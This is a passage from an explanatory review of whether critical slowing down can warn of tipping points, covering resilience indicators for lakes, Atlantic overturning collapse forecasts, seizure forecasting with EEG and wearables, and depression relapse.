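Marten Scheffer, whose 2009 review had made the signals popular, accepted much of the criticism. He told *Resource* that nobody can ever predict a shift, because chance plays a part, but that one can measure whether a system is losing resilience. To avoid misunderstanding, his group now called the statistics "indicators of resilience" rather than "early warning signals".

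This more modest claim fits the mathematics better, because the formulas relate variance and autocorrelation to the recovery rate but don't predict when a transition will happen. Slower recovery may also matter to managers even where no threshold exists, since a forest that takes 30 years to regrow after a fire is in trouble if fires come every 20 years. Dakos and colleagues propose using satellite data to draw resilience maps, which would rank similar places at a given moment and help managers decide which to protect first.

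A ranking can still be wrong. According to Resource, Scheffer acknowledged in 2015 that temperature differences also alter the speed of recovery. A cold lake may recover slowly because everything in it grows slowly, so it could look fragile beside a warmer lake that is closer to a threshold. Changes of instrument can also distort comparisons over time. Dakos and colleagues note that long satellite records often combine several instruments, and that newer ones are usually less noisy. Replacing an old sensor can therefore raise autocorrelation and lower variance even if the vegetation has not changed. An analyst who sees the two move in opposite directions has reason to suspect a sensor change.

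The best test of a resilience map would be whether the places it marks as fragile recover more slowly after the next drought, fire or heatwave. Some existing evidence suggests that they do. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes describe satellite studies in which vegetation recovered more slowly after repeated drought in areas thought to be vulnerable, and analyses of the Great Barrier Reef in which coral recovery slowed before algae took over some sections. But they stress that tests made in advance, on data not used to develop the method, remain rare.

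O'Brien and colleagues also favour measuring stability, though with different tools. Some newer methods estimate how strongly each species affects the others and use this to calculate whether a small disturbance would grow or fade. These methods don't assume that the community is close to a steady state, and they can be useful in systems with no second state to tip into. One of them identified vulnerable periods in a fish community. However, the methods need records of several interacting species, and a calculated loss of stability still has to match how the community responds to a disturbance.

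Resilience indicators could be useful even if they were wrong about some lakes. With the imaginary signal described earlier, a water authority could inspect 230 lakes out of 1,000 and find 40 of the 50 that were going to tip. With the best single indicator in the nine-lake study, it would have to inspect about 516 lakes to find 31 of the 50. Inspecting 516 lakes chosen at random would find about 26.

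## What do the signals say about the Atlantic overturning and other climate tipping points?

Over the past century, temperature and salinity in the North Atlantic have become slower to recover from disturbances, as theory predicts they would if the ocean current that warms the region were losing stability. The records don't show when the current might collapse, and researchers disagree about whether it could do so under realistic warming. The method is also hard to check here, because direct measurements of the current cover little more than 20 years.

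### Abrupt shifts in the distant past

In 2008 Vasilis Dakos and colleagues looked for slowing down before eight ancient climate shifts, using records such as sediments and ice cores. The shifts included the cooling that ended a warm period about 34 million years ago, the ends of the last four glacial periods and the drying of North Africa. Autocorrelation rose before all eight. But they only studied records that ended in a shift, so they couldn't count false positives.

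Greenland ice cores also record more than 20 abrupt warmings, known as Dansgaard–Oeschger events, during the last glacial period. In 2010 Peter Ditlevsen and Sigfus Johnsen searched a detailed ice core for a joint rise in variance and autocorrelation before these events and did not find one. They concluded that chance fluctuations had probably caused the warmings, which would make these events almost impossible to predict.

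A missing signal is weak evidence for that conclusion, because slowing can occur without being detectable in the record. *Observation-based early-warning signals for a collapse of the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation* (Boers, 2021) cites later studies that did find signals before the glacial warmings, in fluctuations lasting decades. Searching only those fluctuations can reveal a signal that other variability obscures, but it also gives researchers more chances to find one by luck.

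These events matter today because many researchers think the Atlantic current switched between a strong and a weak state during them. In June 2026, 61 experts on oceans, past climates and dynamical systems met to discuss whether the current could collapse. *Collapse of the Atlantic Ocean circulation* (MacGilchrist, Frajka-Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that they broadly agreed that the evidence for a total collapse during two cold spells near the end of the last glacial period is weaker than scientists once thought. They still considered it almost certain that the current's strength and structure changed.

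### Temperature as a stand-in for the current

The Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation, or AMOC, carries warm, salty water north near the surface. The water cools, becomes denser, sinks and returns south at depth. A weaker current brings less salt north, so the surface water there becomes less dense and sinks less readily, which weakens the current further. This positive feedback could make the current collapse.

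Simple models of this feedback have two stable states and a fold. Complex climate models give differing results. In some, the current shuts down when researchers add enough fresh water to the North Atlantic. In the models that *Continued Atlantic overturning circulation even under climate extremes* examines, it levels off at a weaker strength, even under extreme greenhouse warming or large additions of fresh water. The models may be too stable, a concern Boers shares. We therefore don't yet know whether the real current can undergo the kind of transition that critical slowing down should precede.

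Instruments have monitored the Atlantic overturning continuously only since 2004. *Physics-based early warning signal shows that AMOC is on tipping course* reports that it weakened until 2012 and then strengthened again. *Early warning signal for a tipping point suggested by a millennial Atlantic Multidecadal Variability reconstruction* cites climate-model research indicating that detecting an approaching shift may take hundreds of years of data.

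Researchers therefore use sea-surface temperature as a proxy, since temperature records go back to the nineteenth century. A patch of ocean south of Greenland, often called the warming hole, has cooled while almost everywhere else has warmed. A weaker current would explain this because it would deliver less heat. The usual index is the average temperature of this region minus the global average, which removes the general warming, and a fall in the index suggests that the current is weakening.

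But winds, clouds and air pollution also affect the temperature there, and the temperature's relationship with the current may not be constant. *Regime shifts of AMOC-sea surface temperature relationship* finds two points in climate-model simulations where temperature becomes more or less sensitive to the current.

Researchers disagree even on what the proxies imply about the current's average strength. Rahmstorf and Caesar (2026), in *The AMOC is weakening*, conclude that several lines of evidence strongly support a past and continuing slowdown. *Disentangled Fingerprints suggest no historical weakening of Atlantic Overturning and Subpolar Gyre* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion. Using a proxy for early warning is more demanding than using it to detect a trend, because the speed at which the proxy recovers from disturbances must also depend on the current's stability.

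### Slowing in eight indices

Boers calculated early-warning signals for eight indices of the Atlantic overturning circulation, four based on temperature since 1870 and four on salinity since 1900. The indices included averages over the North and South Atlantic and over the region south of Greenland. Variance, autocorrelation and a direct estimate of the recovery rate all pointed towards a loss of stability in almost every index.

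The recovery-rate estimate is the most useful of these because it allows for changes in the noise's own autocorrelation, which can cause false alarms when autocorrelation is used as the warning signal. Boers gives the rate a negative sign, so it rises as recovery slows. A rate of −1 means a deviation is gone by the next measurement, and a rate of 0 means it doesn't decay. Over the past century, the estimates rose from close to −1 to close to 0, and Boers concluded that the current may have lost almost all its stability.

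Several of the eight indices cover much the same water, so they are not eight independent tests. The significance test was also less strict than it could have been. Boers compared each trend with artificial versions of the indicator series, whereas the same group later created artificial versions of the original temperature series and recalculated the indicator from them.

Climate models give some support for the general approach. *Early warning signals of Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation collapse in a fully coupled climate model* (Boulton, Allison and Lenton, 2014) found signals before a simulated collapse that researchers had forced by adding fresh water. Boers notes that autocorrelation in the observed indices evolved much as it did in that simulation. But the workshop participants doubted that such experiments are a good guide to global warming, which may weaken the current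 by reducing the heat the ocean releases to the atmosphere.

Boers also tested 15 climate models from CMIP5, an older international comparison project. The simulated current recovered significantly more slowly over time in six models, and the temperature index did so in three, but no model showed both. So, at least in these models, slowing in the index was not a sign of slowing in the current.

### From a trend to a date

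Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2023), in *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, estimated when the current would reach its threshold. They assumed that it had been in equilibrium until some date and had approached a fold at a constant speed since then. If that is right, the square of the recovery rate, which is proportional to the remaining distance to the fold, should fall along a straight line and reach zero on the date of the fold.

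"Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation" used monthly temperatures from 1870 to 2020. A straight-line decline beginning in 1924 fitted best and, when extended, reached zero in 2057. A second method, which fitted the fold equation directly to the data, gave 2065, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 2037 to 2109.

The first method extrapolates far beyond the data. On the fitted line, the recovery time rose from about four months in 1924 to about six months in the mid-1990s, the middle of the most recent window. The method infers the rest of the path to the threshold from the shape of the fold equation.

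The result also depends on how the index allows for global warming. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen subtracted twice the global average temperature instead of the usual single amount, because this best matched a separate estimate of the current's strength between 1957 and 2004. They reported what happens with other choices:

| Multiple of global temperature subtracted | Estimated date | 95% confidence interval |
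|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2123 | 2075–2288 |
| 2 | 2065 | 2037–2109 |
| 3 | 2068 | 2037–2101 |

They acknowledged that the true uncertainty would be larger if the model were wrong, and that a collapse might be only partial.

Ben-Yami, Morr and colleagues, including Boers, argued in *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components* (2024) that no such date is reliable. They first ran 10,000 simulations of a system that cannot tip, but whose average falls and whose noise becomes more autocorrelated over time. The method that fits the fold equation gave a collapse date in every run. Extrapolating autocorrelation gave one in about three-quarters of the runs. Extrapolating the recovery rate with Boers's correction still gave one in about half, because noise makes the estimate of a flat trend slope slightly towards the threshold half the time.

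The estimated dates can also be wrong when a fold does lie ahead. In further simulations, noise whose memory lengthened over time made them too early. The method also assumes that the overturning approaches the fold at a constant rate, which is doubtful. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen had pointed out that the logarithm of carbon dioxide concentration, which determines its warming effect, has risen almost linearly in the industrial period. Ben-Yami and colleagues reply that this would continue only in an extreme scenario with rapid growth in fossil-fuel use. Air pollution has probably also offset some of the overturning's weakening in recent decades.

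A model that fits past data well doesn't necessarily forecast well. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen treated their model's close fit as evidence for the model. But when Ben-Yami and colleagues fitted the same equation to data from a slightly more complex model of the current, the fit looked similarly good even though the predicted tipping dates were too early.

The temperature data may be the most serious problem. Ships took few measurements in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, so the makers of global datasets fill the gaps statistically. In the dataset that Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen used, this procedure dampens fluctuations where data are scarce, so variance rises artificially as coverage improves. They found variance the better of their two indicators because it needs a shorter record, but gap-filling also distorts it more. Of the datasets Ben-Yami and colleagues compared, only this one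 showed variance rising over the whole period.

Switching datasets while keeping the same index and method moved the estimated collapse date from this century to after the year 3000. Using other indices moved it beyond 4700. Allowing for the known uncertainties in the observations gave a range from 2050 to infinity (no collapse), which is of no use for planning.

The Atlantic overturning may have no fixed threshold for collapse. In *Failure to track a stable AMOC state under rapid climate change*, van Westen, Börner and Dijkstra (2026) raised carbon dioxide at different speeds in a climate model. The overturning remained stable up to 5.5°C of global warming when carbon dioxide rose by 0.5 parts per million a year, but collapsed at about 2°C with faster increases. If the real ocean behaves similarly, the risk depends on the speed of warming as well as the amount, and extrapolating towards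 a single critical value will miss part of that risk.

Ben-Yami and colleagues do not reject the observed slowing. They argue that a trend in the recovery rate is much less sensitive to these problems than an estimated tipping date, and that the trend remains significant after allowing for uncertainty in the data, although its size varies widely.

### Do climate models support the observed signal?

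In October 2026 the same group published a study in *PLOS Climate* that tested the temperature index on 27 newer climate models (Ben-Yami, Boers and colleagues, 2026). No model showed the consistent slowing found in the observed index, and most showed none in the simulated current either. The group concluded that nothing unrelated to the current produces such a signal in these models, so the observed slowing probably reflects a change in the real current.

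*No critical slowing down in the Atlantic Overturning Circulation in historical CMIP6 simulations* (Ben-Yami, Blaschke and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, analysed 133 model simulations of the period from 1850 to 2014. Recovery in the temperature index slowed significantly in four of them, fewer than the seven or so expected by chance. No simulation showed significant signals in the index's recovery rate, variance and autocorrelation together, whereas the observations show all three. The index therefore seems unlikely to give a false alarm if the real climate behaves like these models.

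However, besides having a low rate of false alarms, the index must be more likely to show slowing when the current is losing stability. The 2024 results allow a rough test of this, because the simulated current itself showed significant slowing at one or both of two latitudes in 28 simulations. The index showed slowing in one of those 28 (4 per cent) and in three of the other 105 (3 per cent), so it barely distinguished the two groups.

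If the current was losing stability in the 28 simulations, the index failed to detect it in almost all of them. If it wasn't, the simulations include no known loss of stability on which to test the index. The 2024 version therefore concluded that the models could neither confirm nor refute the index's value as a warning.

The inference also requires trusting the models about other processes while doubting them about the current. A conference poster for the study (Ben-Yami, Blaschke and colleagues, 2026) states the assumption that at least some models represent well any other process that could slow the index. Yet the researchers also suspect that the models make the current too stable. A model could get the current wrong and everything else right, but the two are hard to separate in a region where the current, the winds and the sea surface influence one another. In many of the simulations,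 the current strengthened over the historical period, perhaps because the models exaggerate the effect of air pollution, whereas the observed index fell.

Simulated temperature records are also complete from 1850, so the comparison cannot rule out a signal caused by changes in how ships and instruments sampled the real ocean. The group's separate analysis of data uncertainty addresses this problem, and the case for a real signal relies on that analysis as much as on the models.

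Another possibility is that the signal comes from the subpolar gyre, the rotating currents south of Greenland, which may have its own tipping point. In four of the simulations, the gyre later collapsed abruptly, and the index showed no slowing beforehand. Ben-Yami and colleagues take this as reassurance that people using the index would not mistake a collapse of the gyre for one of the whole circulation. It is also a little worrying, because the index gave no warning of a collapse in the region whose temperature it measures.

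The study makes some explanations for a false alarm less likely, which modestly strengthens the case that the observed slowing reflects a real change in the current. It provides no evidence about how close a collapse might be.

### The problem of false alarms

The participants in the June workshop broadly agreed that signals such as critical slowing down are "not yet fit for purpose" in the real world. According to MacGilchrist and colleagues, the two main reasons are that the signals are not informative enough without a better physical understanding of the ocean and that false positives are a significant concern. The participants agreed that the current will weaken as the world warms, but disagreed about whether it has already weakened since about 1850, whether the warming hole is a reliable proxy and whether realistic warming could tip the current.

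One response is to look for a signal specific to the Atlantic. *Physics-based early warning signal shows that AMOC is on tipping course* proposes tracking how much fresh water the current carries across the Atlantic's southern boundary, a quantity closely related to the salt feedback. Such a signal requires a model of the system but is easier to check against a known mechanism.

Arctic sea ice is a clear example of a false positive. Wagner and Eisenman (2015) studied a model in *False alarms* in which the ice retreats as the climate warms. Their conference summary, *Early Warning Signals for Abrupt Change Raise False Alarm During Sea Ice Loss* (2015), reports that the model has no bifurcation and that the retreat doesn't speed up as the ice disappears. Even so, the autocorrelation of summer ice area rises, though its variance falls.

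Eisenman (2018) attributes the slowing to a change in effective heat capacity, the amount of heat needed to warm the system by one degree. As ice gives way to open water, the ocean stores more heat and its temperature changes more slowly. In a simplified model, C dT/dt = −BT plus random heating, where T is a small deviation in temperature, C is the heat capacity and B is the strength of the processes that restore equilibrium. The recovery rate is B/C, and the variance is proportional to 1/(BC). If C quadruples while B stays the same, recovery takes four times as long and the variance falls by three-quarters, but the system is no closer to a threshold.

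Requiring both indicators to rise would avoid this particular false alarm, but according to the conference summary, a similar mechanism can raise both when the system has no bifurcation it could physically reach. Boers's correction for changing noise would not help either, because recovery really slows. The 2026 climate-model study is more useful here because its models include changes in ocean heat storage, and these did not produce the observed signal in the Atlantic index.

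### Greenland and the Amazon

*Destabilization of Earth system tipping elements*, a review by Boers, Liu and colleagues (2025) in *Nature Geoscience*, concludes that observations suggest the Greenland ice sheet, the Amazon rainforest and the South American monsoon, as well as the AMOC, have lost stability in recent decades.

In a 2021 study of Greenland, Boers and Martin Rypdal reconstructed changes in the height of the ice from melt rates in three ice cores. All three came from the central-western part of the ice sheet, and Ben-Yami, Morr and colleagues warn that it is highly uncertain how well this area represents the whole. They also caution against treating the threshold in the fitted model as the ice sheet's real threshold.

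Researchers studying the Amazon rely on satellite records, which are prone to the sensor changes described earlier, and it is unclear which measure of vegetation best reflects the forest's stability. Deforestation can also destabilise the forest independently of the climate, so a signal of declining resilience could be genuine without indicating how much warming the forest can withstand.

The four systems also influence one another through the ocean and atmosphere. Slowing in one system can spread to another and produce a false warning there, while other interactions can hide a real one, according to a Planetary Security Initiative (2025) summary of the review. If the Atlantic slows and causes rainfall over the Amazon to fluctuate more slowly, the forest's signal is not independent evidence that the forest is near a threshold. The review calls for a global network to monitor the stability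 of these systems, particularly through satellite observations of vegetation and melting ice (Technical University of Munich, 2025). This would provide better data, but researchers would still need to work out which changes began in the system they were watching.

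## Can slowing down warn of an epileptic seizure?

Variance and autocorrelation in brain recordings rise and fall with seizure risk in many patients, but researchers disagree about whether they rise before individual seizures. Much of the skill in seizure forecasts seems to come from daily and multi-day cycles of risk, which a forecaster can use whether or not seizures are critical transitions.

### Why seizures looked like a good case

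A seizure is a burst of abnormal brain activity that begins abruptly and usually stops by itself. About a third of people with epilepsy keep having seizures despite medication. According to *Neural State Monitoring in the Treatment of Epilepsy*, many patients spend less than 1 per cent of their time in seizures, but not knowing when the next one will come affects all their waking hours.

Early-warning signals are in some ways easier to study in epilepsy than in lakes and oceans. An electroencephalogram (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity hundreds of times a second, and electrodes inside the skull give an especially clear signal. Many patients also have dozens of seizures, so researchers can compare the hours before a seizure with ordinary hours in the same brain.

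In 2014 Viktor Jirsa and co-workers published the Epileptor, a five-equation model that reproduces the main features of many recorded seizures. *Computational Modeling of Seizure Dynamics Using Coupled Neuronal Networks* explains that a slow variable in the model, changing over tens of seconds, moves the neurons from normal activity into a seizure through a fold bifurcation. If real seizures begin this way, slowing should precede them.

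Not all seizures necessarily begin this way. *A taxonomy of seizure dynamotypes* classifies seizures by the bifurcations at which they start and stop, and finds that one patient can have several types. Noise can also start a seizure when the brain is close enough to a bifurcation. *A unified physiological framework of transitions between seizures, sustained ictal activity* adds that some seizures start without a bifurcation.

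### Early predictions and the first implant

Researchers have tried to predict seizures since the 1970s. *Temporally Targeted Interactions With Pathologic Oscillations as Therapeutical Targets in Epilepsy* reports that the first studies used very little data and looked only at the minutes or seconds before seizures. Those studies therefore could not show how often the same patterns appeared when no seizure followed. In 2007 Florian Mormann and colleagues reviewed the field and concluded that many of the early successes had not held up on long, unselected recordings. They called for tests on continuous data and for proper comparisons with chance.

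With continuous data, researchers can measure time in warning, which is the share of all time that a device signals that a seizure is likely. Sensitivity is the share of seizures that occur during these warnings. A device that gave warnings at random for a quarter of the time would catch about a quarter of seizures, so a device is useful only if its sensitivity exceeds its time in warning.

In 2013 Mark Cook and co-workers published the first human trial of an implanted warning device, made by the company NeuroVista. Each of the 15 patients had 16 electrodes on the surface of the brain, near where their seizures seemed to start. While its makers were training it, the device predicted 72 per cent of seizures and was in a warning state 31 per cent of the time. Once patients began to receive the warnings, it predicted 58 per cent and was in a warning state 25 per cent of the time. The trial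 also gave researchers months or years of recordings from each patient.

### Two opposed results

Maturana, Meisel and colleagues found slowing in the NeuroVista recordings (*Critical slowing down as a biomarker for seizure susceptibility*, 2020), but Wilkat, Rings and Lehnertz had found none in recordings from patients in hospital (*No evidence for critical slowing down prior to human epileptic seizures*, 2019).

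| | Maturana and colleagues | Wilkat and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 14 | 28 |
| Seizures | 2,871 | 105 |
| Average recording per patient | About 17 months | About 3 days |
| Indicators of slowing | Variance and the width of the autocorrelation function | Variance and autocorrelation at a lag of 30 milliseconds |
| Time scale | Seconds to days | Half an hour to 4 hours before a seizure |
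| Main finding | Seizures cluster at particular phases of slow cycles in the indicators | No clear evidence of slowing before seizures |

Wilkat and colleagues calculated both indicators at about 1,650 places in the patients' brains. At each place they compared the indicators in the hours before seizures with those in the rest of the recording, then repeated the comparison with 19 sets of randomised seizure times. About one place in seven passed this test, but at most of these the indicators pointed to faster recovery before seizures. After further checks, only two or three patients showed signs of slowing, at 1 to 2 per cent of the places recorded.

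Maturana and colleagues looked at two time scales. Close to the start of a seizure, they found the changes they expected from a critical transition in 13 of 14 patients. This result is weaker than it sounds because they counted two patterns. In one, autocorrelation rises and then drops as the seizure begins. In the other, it only drops, which they interpret as a chance disturbance pushing the brain into a seizure. Three patients mostly showed the second pattern, so their seizures came with little sign of slowing. In most of the others, autocorrelation rose sharply very close to the seizure, which would leave little time to act.

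In nine patients, autocorrelation and variance rose gradually over the tens of minutes to hours before a lead seizure, the first in a cluster. In some patients the indicators then stayed high for hours or days, during which further seizures were more likely.

The two studies disagree about the last few hours before a seizure. Wilkat and colleagues tested periods of up to four hours, which overlap with the gradual rises in the nine patients. Maturana and colleagues argue that the studies do not conflict, because the earlier one looked at seconds to minutes and the signals vary over hours and days. Their argument holds only for changes over longer periods, which three days of recording would barely show.

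The short recordings may explain some of the disagreement. If autocorrelation stays high for two days around a seizure, the last four hours will look much like the rest of a three-day recording. EEG signals are also unstable in the weeks after surgeons implant electrodes, and the hospital patients had only recently received theirs. Differences in electrode position seem a less likely explanation, since Maturana and colleagues found that autocorrelation varied similarly at all the sites they recorded.

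### How much of the skill comes from cycles?

All the NeuroVista patients had strong daily cycles in autocorrelation, and some also had cycles lasting between 3 and 30 days. Maturana and colleagues built a forecaster from these cycles and from cycles in variance and in the rate of epileptic spikes (brief abnormal discharges between seizures). It divides each cycle into 20 phases, counts how many past seizures occurred in each phase, and combines the results into a rating of low, medium or high risk.

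They tested it once with all the data, including seizures that happened after each forecast, and once with past data only. The last column of the table below shows how much warning a patient with one seizure every ten days would receive for each seizure caught, if the average results applied to that patient.

| Forecast | Sensitivity | Time in warning | Hours of warning per seizure caught |
|---|---|---|---|
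| NeuroVista, training | 72% | 31% | 103 |
| NeuroVista, patients warned | 58% | 25% | 103 |
| Cycles, all data | 84% | 8% | 23 |
| Cycles, past data only | 77% | 9% | 28 |

The improvement is large, but the studies defined high risk differently and the new forecaster was run on stored data. Maturana and colleagues think most of the improvement came from the longer cycles, because including them greatly reduced the time spent in warning.

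The forecaster relies only on seizures clustering at some phase of the cycle. The indicators don't have to rise before a seizure, so the forecaster's success is not a direct test of slowing. In four patients, most seizures came while autocorrelation and variance were falling, and the forecaster could learn that pattern as well as the opposite one.

Seizures might follow the cycles for reasons unrelated to a threshold. Hormones, sleep and medication, for example, vary over the day and may affect both the EEG and the risk of a seizure. Wilkat and colleagues also found strong daily rhythms in their indicators and suspected that sleep obscured any slowing before seizures. *Falling asleep follows a predictable bifurcation dynamic* (2025) describes sleep onset as a bifurcation. If that is right, rising autocorrelation in the evening may reflect sleep rather than an approaching seizure.

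In *Critical dynamics and interictal epileptiform discharge*, Kashyap, Müller and colleagues (2024) compared how closely seizures followed the cycles of five brain-signal measures and of a 24-hour clock in 23 patients, each recorded for several days. A score of 1 means that every seizure came at the same phase of a cycle, and 0 means that seizures came at no preferred phase. Variance scored 0.37, the spike rate 0.29 and the clock 0.18. Autocorrelation over time, the most direct measure of slowing, scored 0.26, the lowest of the five brain measures.

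These scores suggest that the EEG contains some information about risk that a clock does not, but they don't show that slowing is the source. Variance and the spike rate tended to rise together. Spikes are large deflections in the EEG, so more of them raise its variance even if the brain recovers from disturbances as quickly as before.

*Rhythms in longitudinal thalamic recordings are linked to seizure risk* (Zhang et al., 2026) found cycles in recordings from the thalamus, a relay centre deep in the brain. Patients' self-reported seizures clustered at particular phases of these cycles. Forecasts improved when they used the size of the cycle at each moment as well as its phase. The time of day doesn't reveal the cycle's size, so this too suggests that brain signals provide information beyond the time of day. Forecasts based on a patient's record of past seizures would be a tougher comparison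 than forecasts based on the time of day, because the record can also reveal multi-day cycles.

Cycles and slowing could still be parts of the same process. Maturana and colleagues suggest that the daily cycle may move some brains in and out of a range where normal activity and seizures are both stable. Testing this would require checking whether autocorrelation predicts seizures among moments at the same phase of the cycle. If a patient's riskiest evenings were also those with unusually slow recovery, that would be much better evidence for the theory than seizures and slowing following the same cycle.

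Cycles are useful to patients whatever their cause. In a study by Timothée Proix, Maxime Baud and co-workers, reported in Physician's Weekly, hourly forecasts beat chance in all 18 patients of the group used to develop the method. In an accompanying editorial, Mark Cook pointed out that such cycles could extend forecasts from minutes or hours to days.

### Measuring recovery directly

Researchers can also disturb the brain slightly and measure its response. Lepeu, van Maren and colleagues did this in *The critical dynamics of hippocampal seizures* (2024) while using drugs to change how excitable the neurons were, much as other researchers changed the nutrients in a lake. They studied 17 healthy mice and ten patients with epilepsy, though not every patient took part in every test.

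In mice, a calming drug nearly doubled the amount of stimulation needed to start a seizure, and a stimulant reduced it by 17 per cent. The stimulant also raised variance by 26 per cent and autocorrelation by 14 per cent. In six patients, a calming drug lowered variance by 16 per cent and autocorrelation by 6 per cent. These changes are all in the direction the fold predicts, but some other changes the researchers looked for were too small to be significant.

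The response to a single test pulse was more informative. A classifier using a quarter of a second of data was right 83 per cent of the time about whether a mouse had received the calming drug, the stimulant or neither, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. Individual statistics such as variance, calculated from four seconds of undisturbed recording, gave about 50 per cent accuracy, and several of them together gave 76 per cent. Longer recordings might have narrowed the gap.

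Lepeu and colleagues then gave eight mice enough of the stimulant to cause seizures. The response to test pulses was slightly larger up to ten minutes before a seizure, and in the last four minutes it was 54 per cent larger than at the start. This is good evidence that warning signs can appear as a brain approaches a seizure threshold. But the researchers inferred slower recovery from the size of the response, and excitable neurons might respond more strongly without taking longer to recover. Natural seizures may also begin without a steady push towards the threshold.

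In *Seizure forecasting by tracking cortical response to electrical stimulation*, Laiou, Kraljevic and colleagues (2025) tried the approach on eight hospital patients. They stimulated each patient's brain every five minutes for about a day and calculated the variance and autocorrelation of the EEG after each stimulus. The forecasts had a sensitivity of 88 per cent and were in warning 14 per cent of the time, a difference of 74 percentage points. Using the EEG just before each stimulus gave a difference of 54 points.

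The sensitivity was measured on only one seizure per patient. Laiou and colleagues also tried five periods after the stimuli, and only one, about four seconds after the first pulse, worked well in most patients. In two patients, the seizure came within about two hours of the start, so all the data that counted as far from a seizure came after it. When the researchers stopped using future data to scale the measurements, they could test only five patients, and the difference fell from 74 points to 59. Without stimulation, the difference fell from 54 points to 34.

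### New devices and trials

Algorithms that forecast seizures well on selected recordings still often do poorly on continuous ones. Acharya, Conrad and colleagues (2025) report in *Multiscale predictive modeling robustly improves the accuracy of pseudo-prospective seizure forecasting* that existing algorithms reach an AUC of about 0.8 on prepared EEG segments, but miss many seizures or spend too long in warning when run continuously.

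Some newer systems do not need implants. *Forecasting epileptic seizures with wearable devices* describes a test on 11 people who wore wristbands for an average of 337 days to record their heart rate and steps. The system combined machine learning with cycles and forecast risk up to 44 days ahead. Its long-range version reduced the time at high risk by 29 per cent while raising sensitivity by 11 per cent. The researchers replayed stored data in order, so the patients did not have to decide how to act on the forecasts.

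One warning device, Episeras (also called mjn-SERAS), is already on the market. Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Intelligentes Mini-EEG kann vor epileptischen Anfällen warnen* (2026) describes it as the first approved non-invasive device that sounds an alarm when it recognises an approaching seizure. An interim analysis of a randomised trial indicates that it detects a large share of seizures in advance and can considerably reduce accidents. Accidents are a better outcome to measure than sensitivity alone, because a device can catch more seizures just by giving more warnings. The time spent under warning will also matter to someone deciding whether to wear it.

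Two other trials will test forecasts as they are made. Syfrah (2025), a site that republishes trial registrations, lists one that began in May 2025 and should finish its main measurements in April 2028. The forecasts will be hidden at first, so that they cannot influence anyone's behaviour, and scored by how sensitivity changes with the time spent under warning. The Mayo Clinic's FORESITE trial, described in FindATrial's *Seizure forecasting with subscalp EEG and wearables to guide epilepsy treatment*, is meant to use forecasts to guide the treatment of about 12 people. It combines wearables with electrodes under the scalp, which can record for long periods without brain surgery.

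## Can it warn of depression, acute illness or an epidemic?

Critical slowing down appears before some relapses of depression but not before most, and simply tracking how restless people feel has worked better. Hospitals mostly rely on scores based on the levels of a patient's vital signs, and the evidence for those scores is much stronger than for measures of fluctuation. Warning signals have the clearest theoretical basis in epidemics, because a disease begins to spread by itself at a known bifurcation, but most indicators failed to rise before Europe's second wave of COVID-19.

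### Sampling mood by phone

Depression could plausibly involve critical transitions because its symptoms can reinforce one another. For example, worry disturbs sleep, and a tired person worries more. Symptoms also sometimes change abruptly. According to *Examining the research methods of early warning signals in clinical psychology* (2025), about half of people in therapy have at least one sudden change. But depression can also return gradually over weeks, which need not involve a threshold.

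To look for slowing, researchers need hundreds of readings from the same person. They usually collect these by ecological momentary assessment, in which a phone prompts people several times a day to rate statements such as "Right now, I feel happy". Asking about the present avoids errors of memory. Five prompts a day for four months yield about 600 readings, more than most lake records contain, though nobody answers every prompt and the readings stop every night.

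In *Critical slowing down as early warning*, Van De Leemput, Wichers and colleagues (2014) studied 535 people from the general population and 93 people with depression. In both samples, people whose symptoms were about to change had emotions with higher autocorrelation and variance than people whose symptoms stayed much the same, and their different emotions rose and fell together more closely. The researchers took this as support for the idea that mood has alternative stable states.

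### Why a difference between people is not a warning

The 2014 study compared different people, using one estimate of each indicator per person, whereas the theory describes change over time within one person. Helmich, Schreuder and colleagues point out in *Slow down and be critical before using early warning signals in psychopathology* (2024) that a single snapshot of each person cannot reveal slowing down.

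Suppose Anna's moods have had an autocorrelation of 0.5 for years and Ben's 0.2. If people like Anna become depressed more often, a study of many such people will find that high autocorrelation predicts depression. But Anna's autocorrelation may be 0.5 every month, including the month before an episode, so a psychiatrist monitoring her would see no warning. Some studies have found that autocorrelation and variance predict worse mental health up to 2.5 years later, which looks more like a lasting difference between people than the approach of a threshold.

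The rating scale can also create differences in variance. Someone who hardly ever feels lonely gives the lowest score almost every time, so their ratings barely vary. If another person is often somewhat lonely, their ratings can both rise and fall. Their higher variance may show only that they are lonelier on average.

### One man stopping his medication

*Critical slowing down as a personalized early warning signal for depression* (Wichers and Groot, 2016) was the first study to follow the signals within one person up to a relapse. A 57-year-old man with a history of depression rated his mood up to ten times a day for 239 days while he came off the antidepressant venlafaxine. His dose fell from 150 milligrams to zero over eight weeks. Neither he nor the researchers knew when the reduction would begin, which makes it less likely that his expectations shaped his answers.

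The reduction ran from day 42 to day 98. Around day 127 his depressive symptoms jumped, and he and his psychiatrist later decided to resume the medication. Autocorrelation and variance, calculated in 30-day windows, had both risen before the jump. He gave 1,474 sets of ratings, about 185 per window, which is plenty by the standards discussed earlier.

The letter reports a significance test only for the jump in symptoms (p = 0.005), not for the rise in the two indicators. It's also unclear what the control parameter was. The dose is the obvious candidate, but it had been at zero for four weeks when the symptoms jumped, so either his brain was still adjusting or something else caused the jump.

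*Early warning signals based on momentary affect dynamics* (Wichers, Smit and Snippe, 2020) found that the signals rose in a second person a month before a similar transition. Two relapses still can't show how often the signals rise in people who stay well.

### Tests in many people

Curtiss, Mischoulon and colleagues (2021), in *Rising early warning signals in affect associated with future changes in depression*, asked 31 patients with depression to rate their emotions daily for eight weeks. They calculated each indicator in 18-day windows and tested whether people with rising indicators got worse. Rising autocorrelation was correlated with worsening symptoms (r = 0.41), while a rising standard deviation was not (r = −0.23). Autocorrelation, standard deviation and the links between emotions all rose in only one patient.

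Curtiss and colleagues acknowledge that their study can't establish that the signal came first, because it measured the indicators and the change in symptoms over the same eight weeks. They also noticed that autocorrelation tended to fall in patients who improved. Approaching a threshold should slow recovery from small disturbances, and so raise autocorrelation, before a sudden improvement as well as before a relapse.

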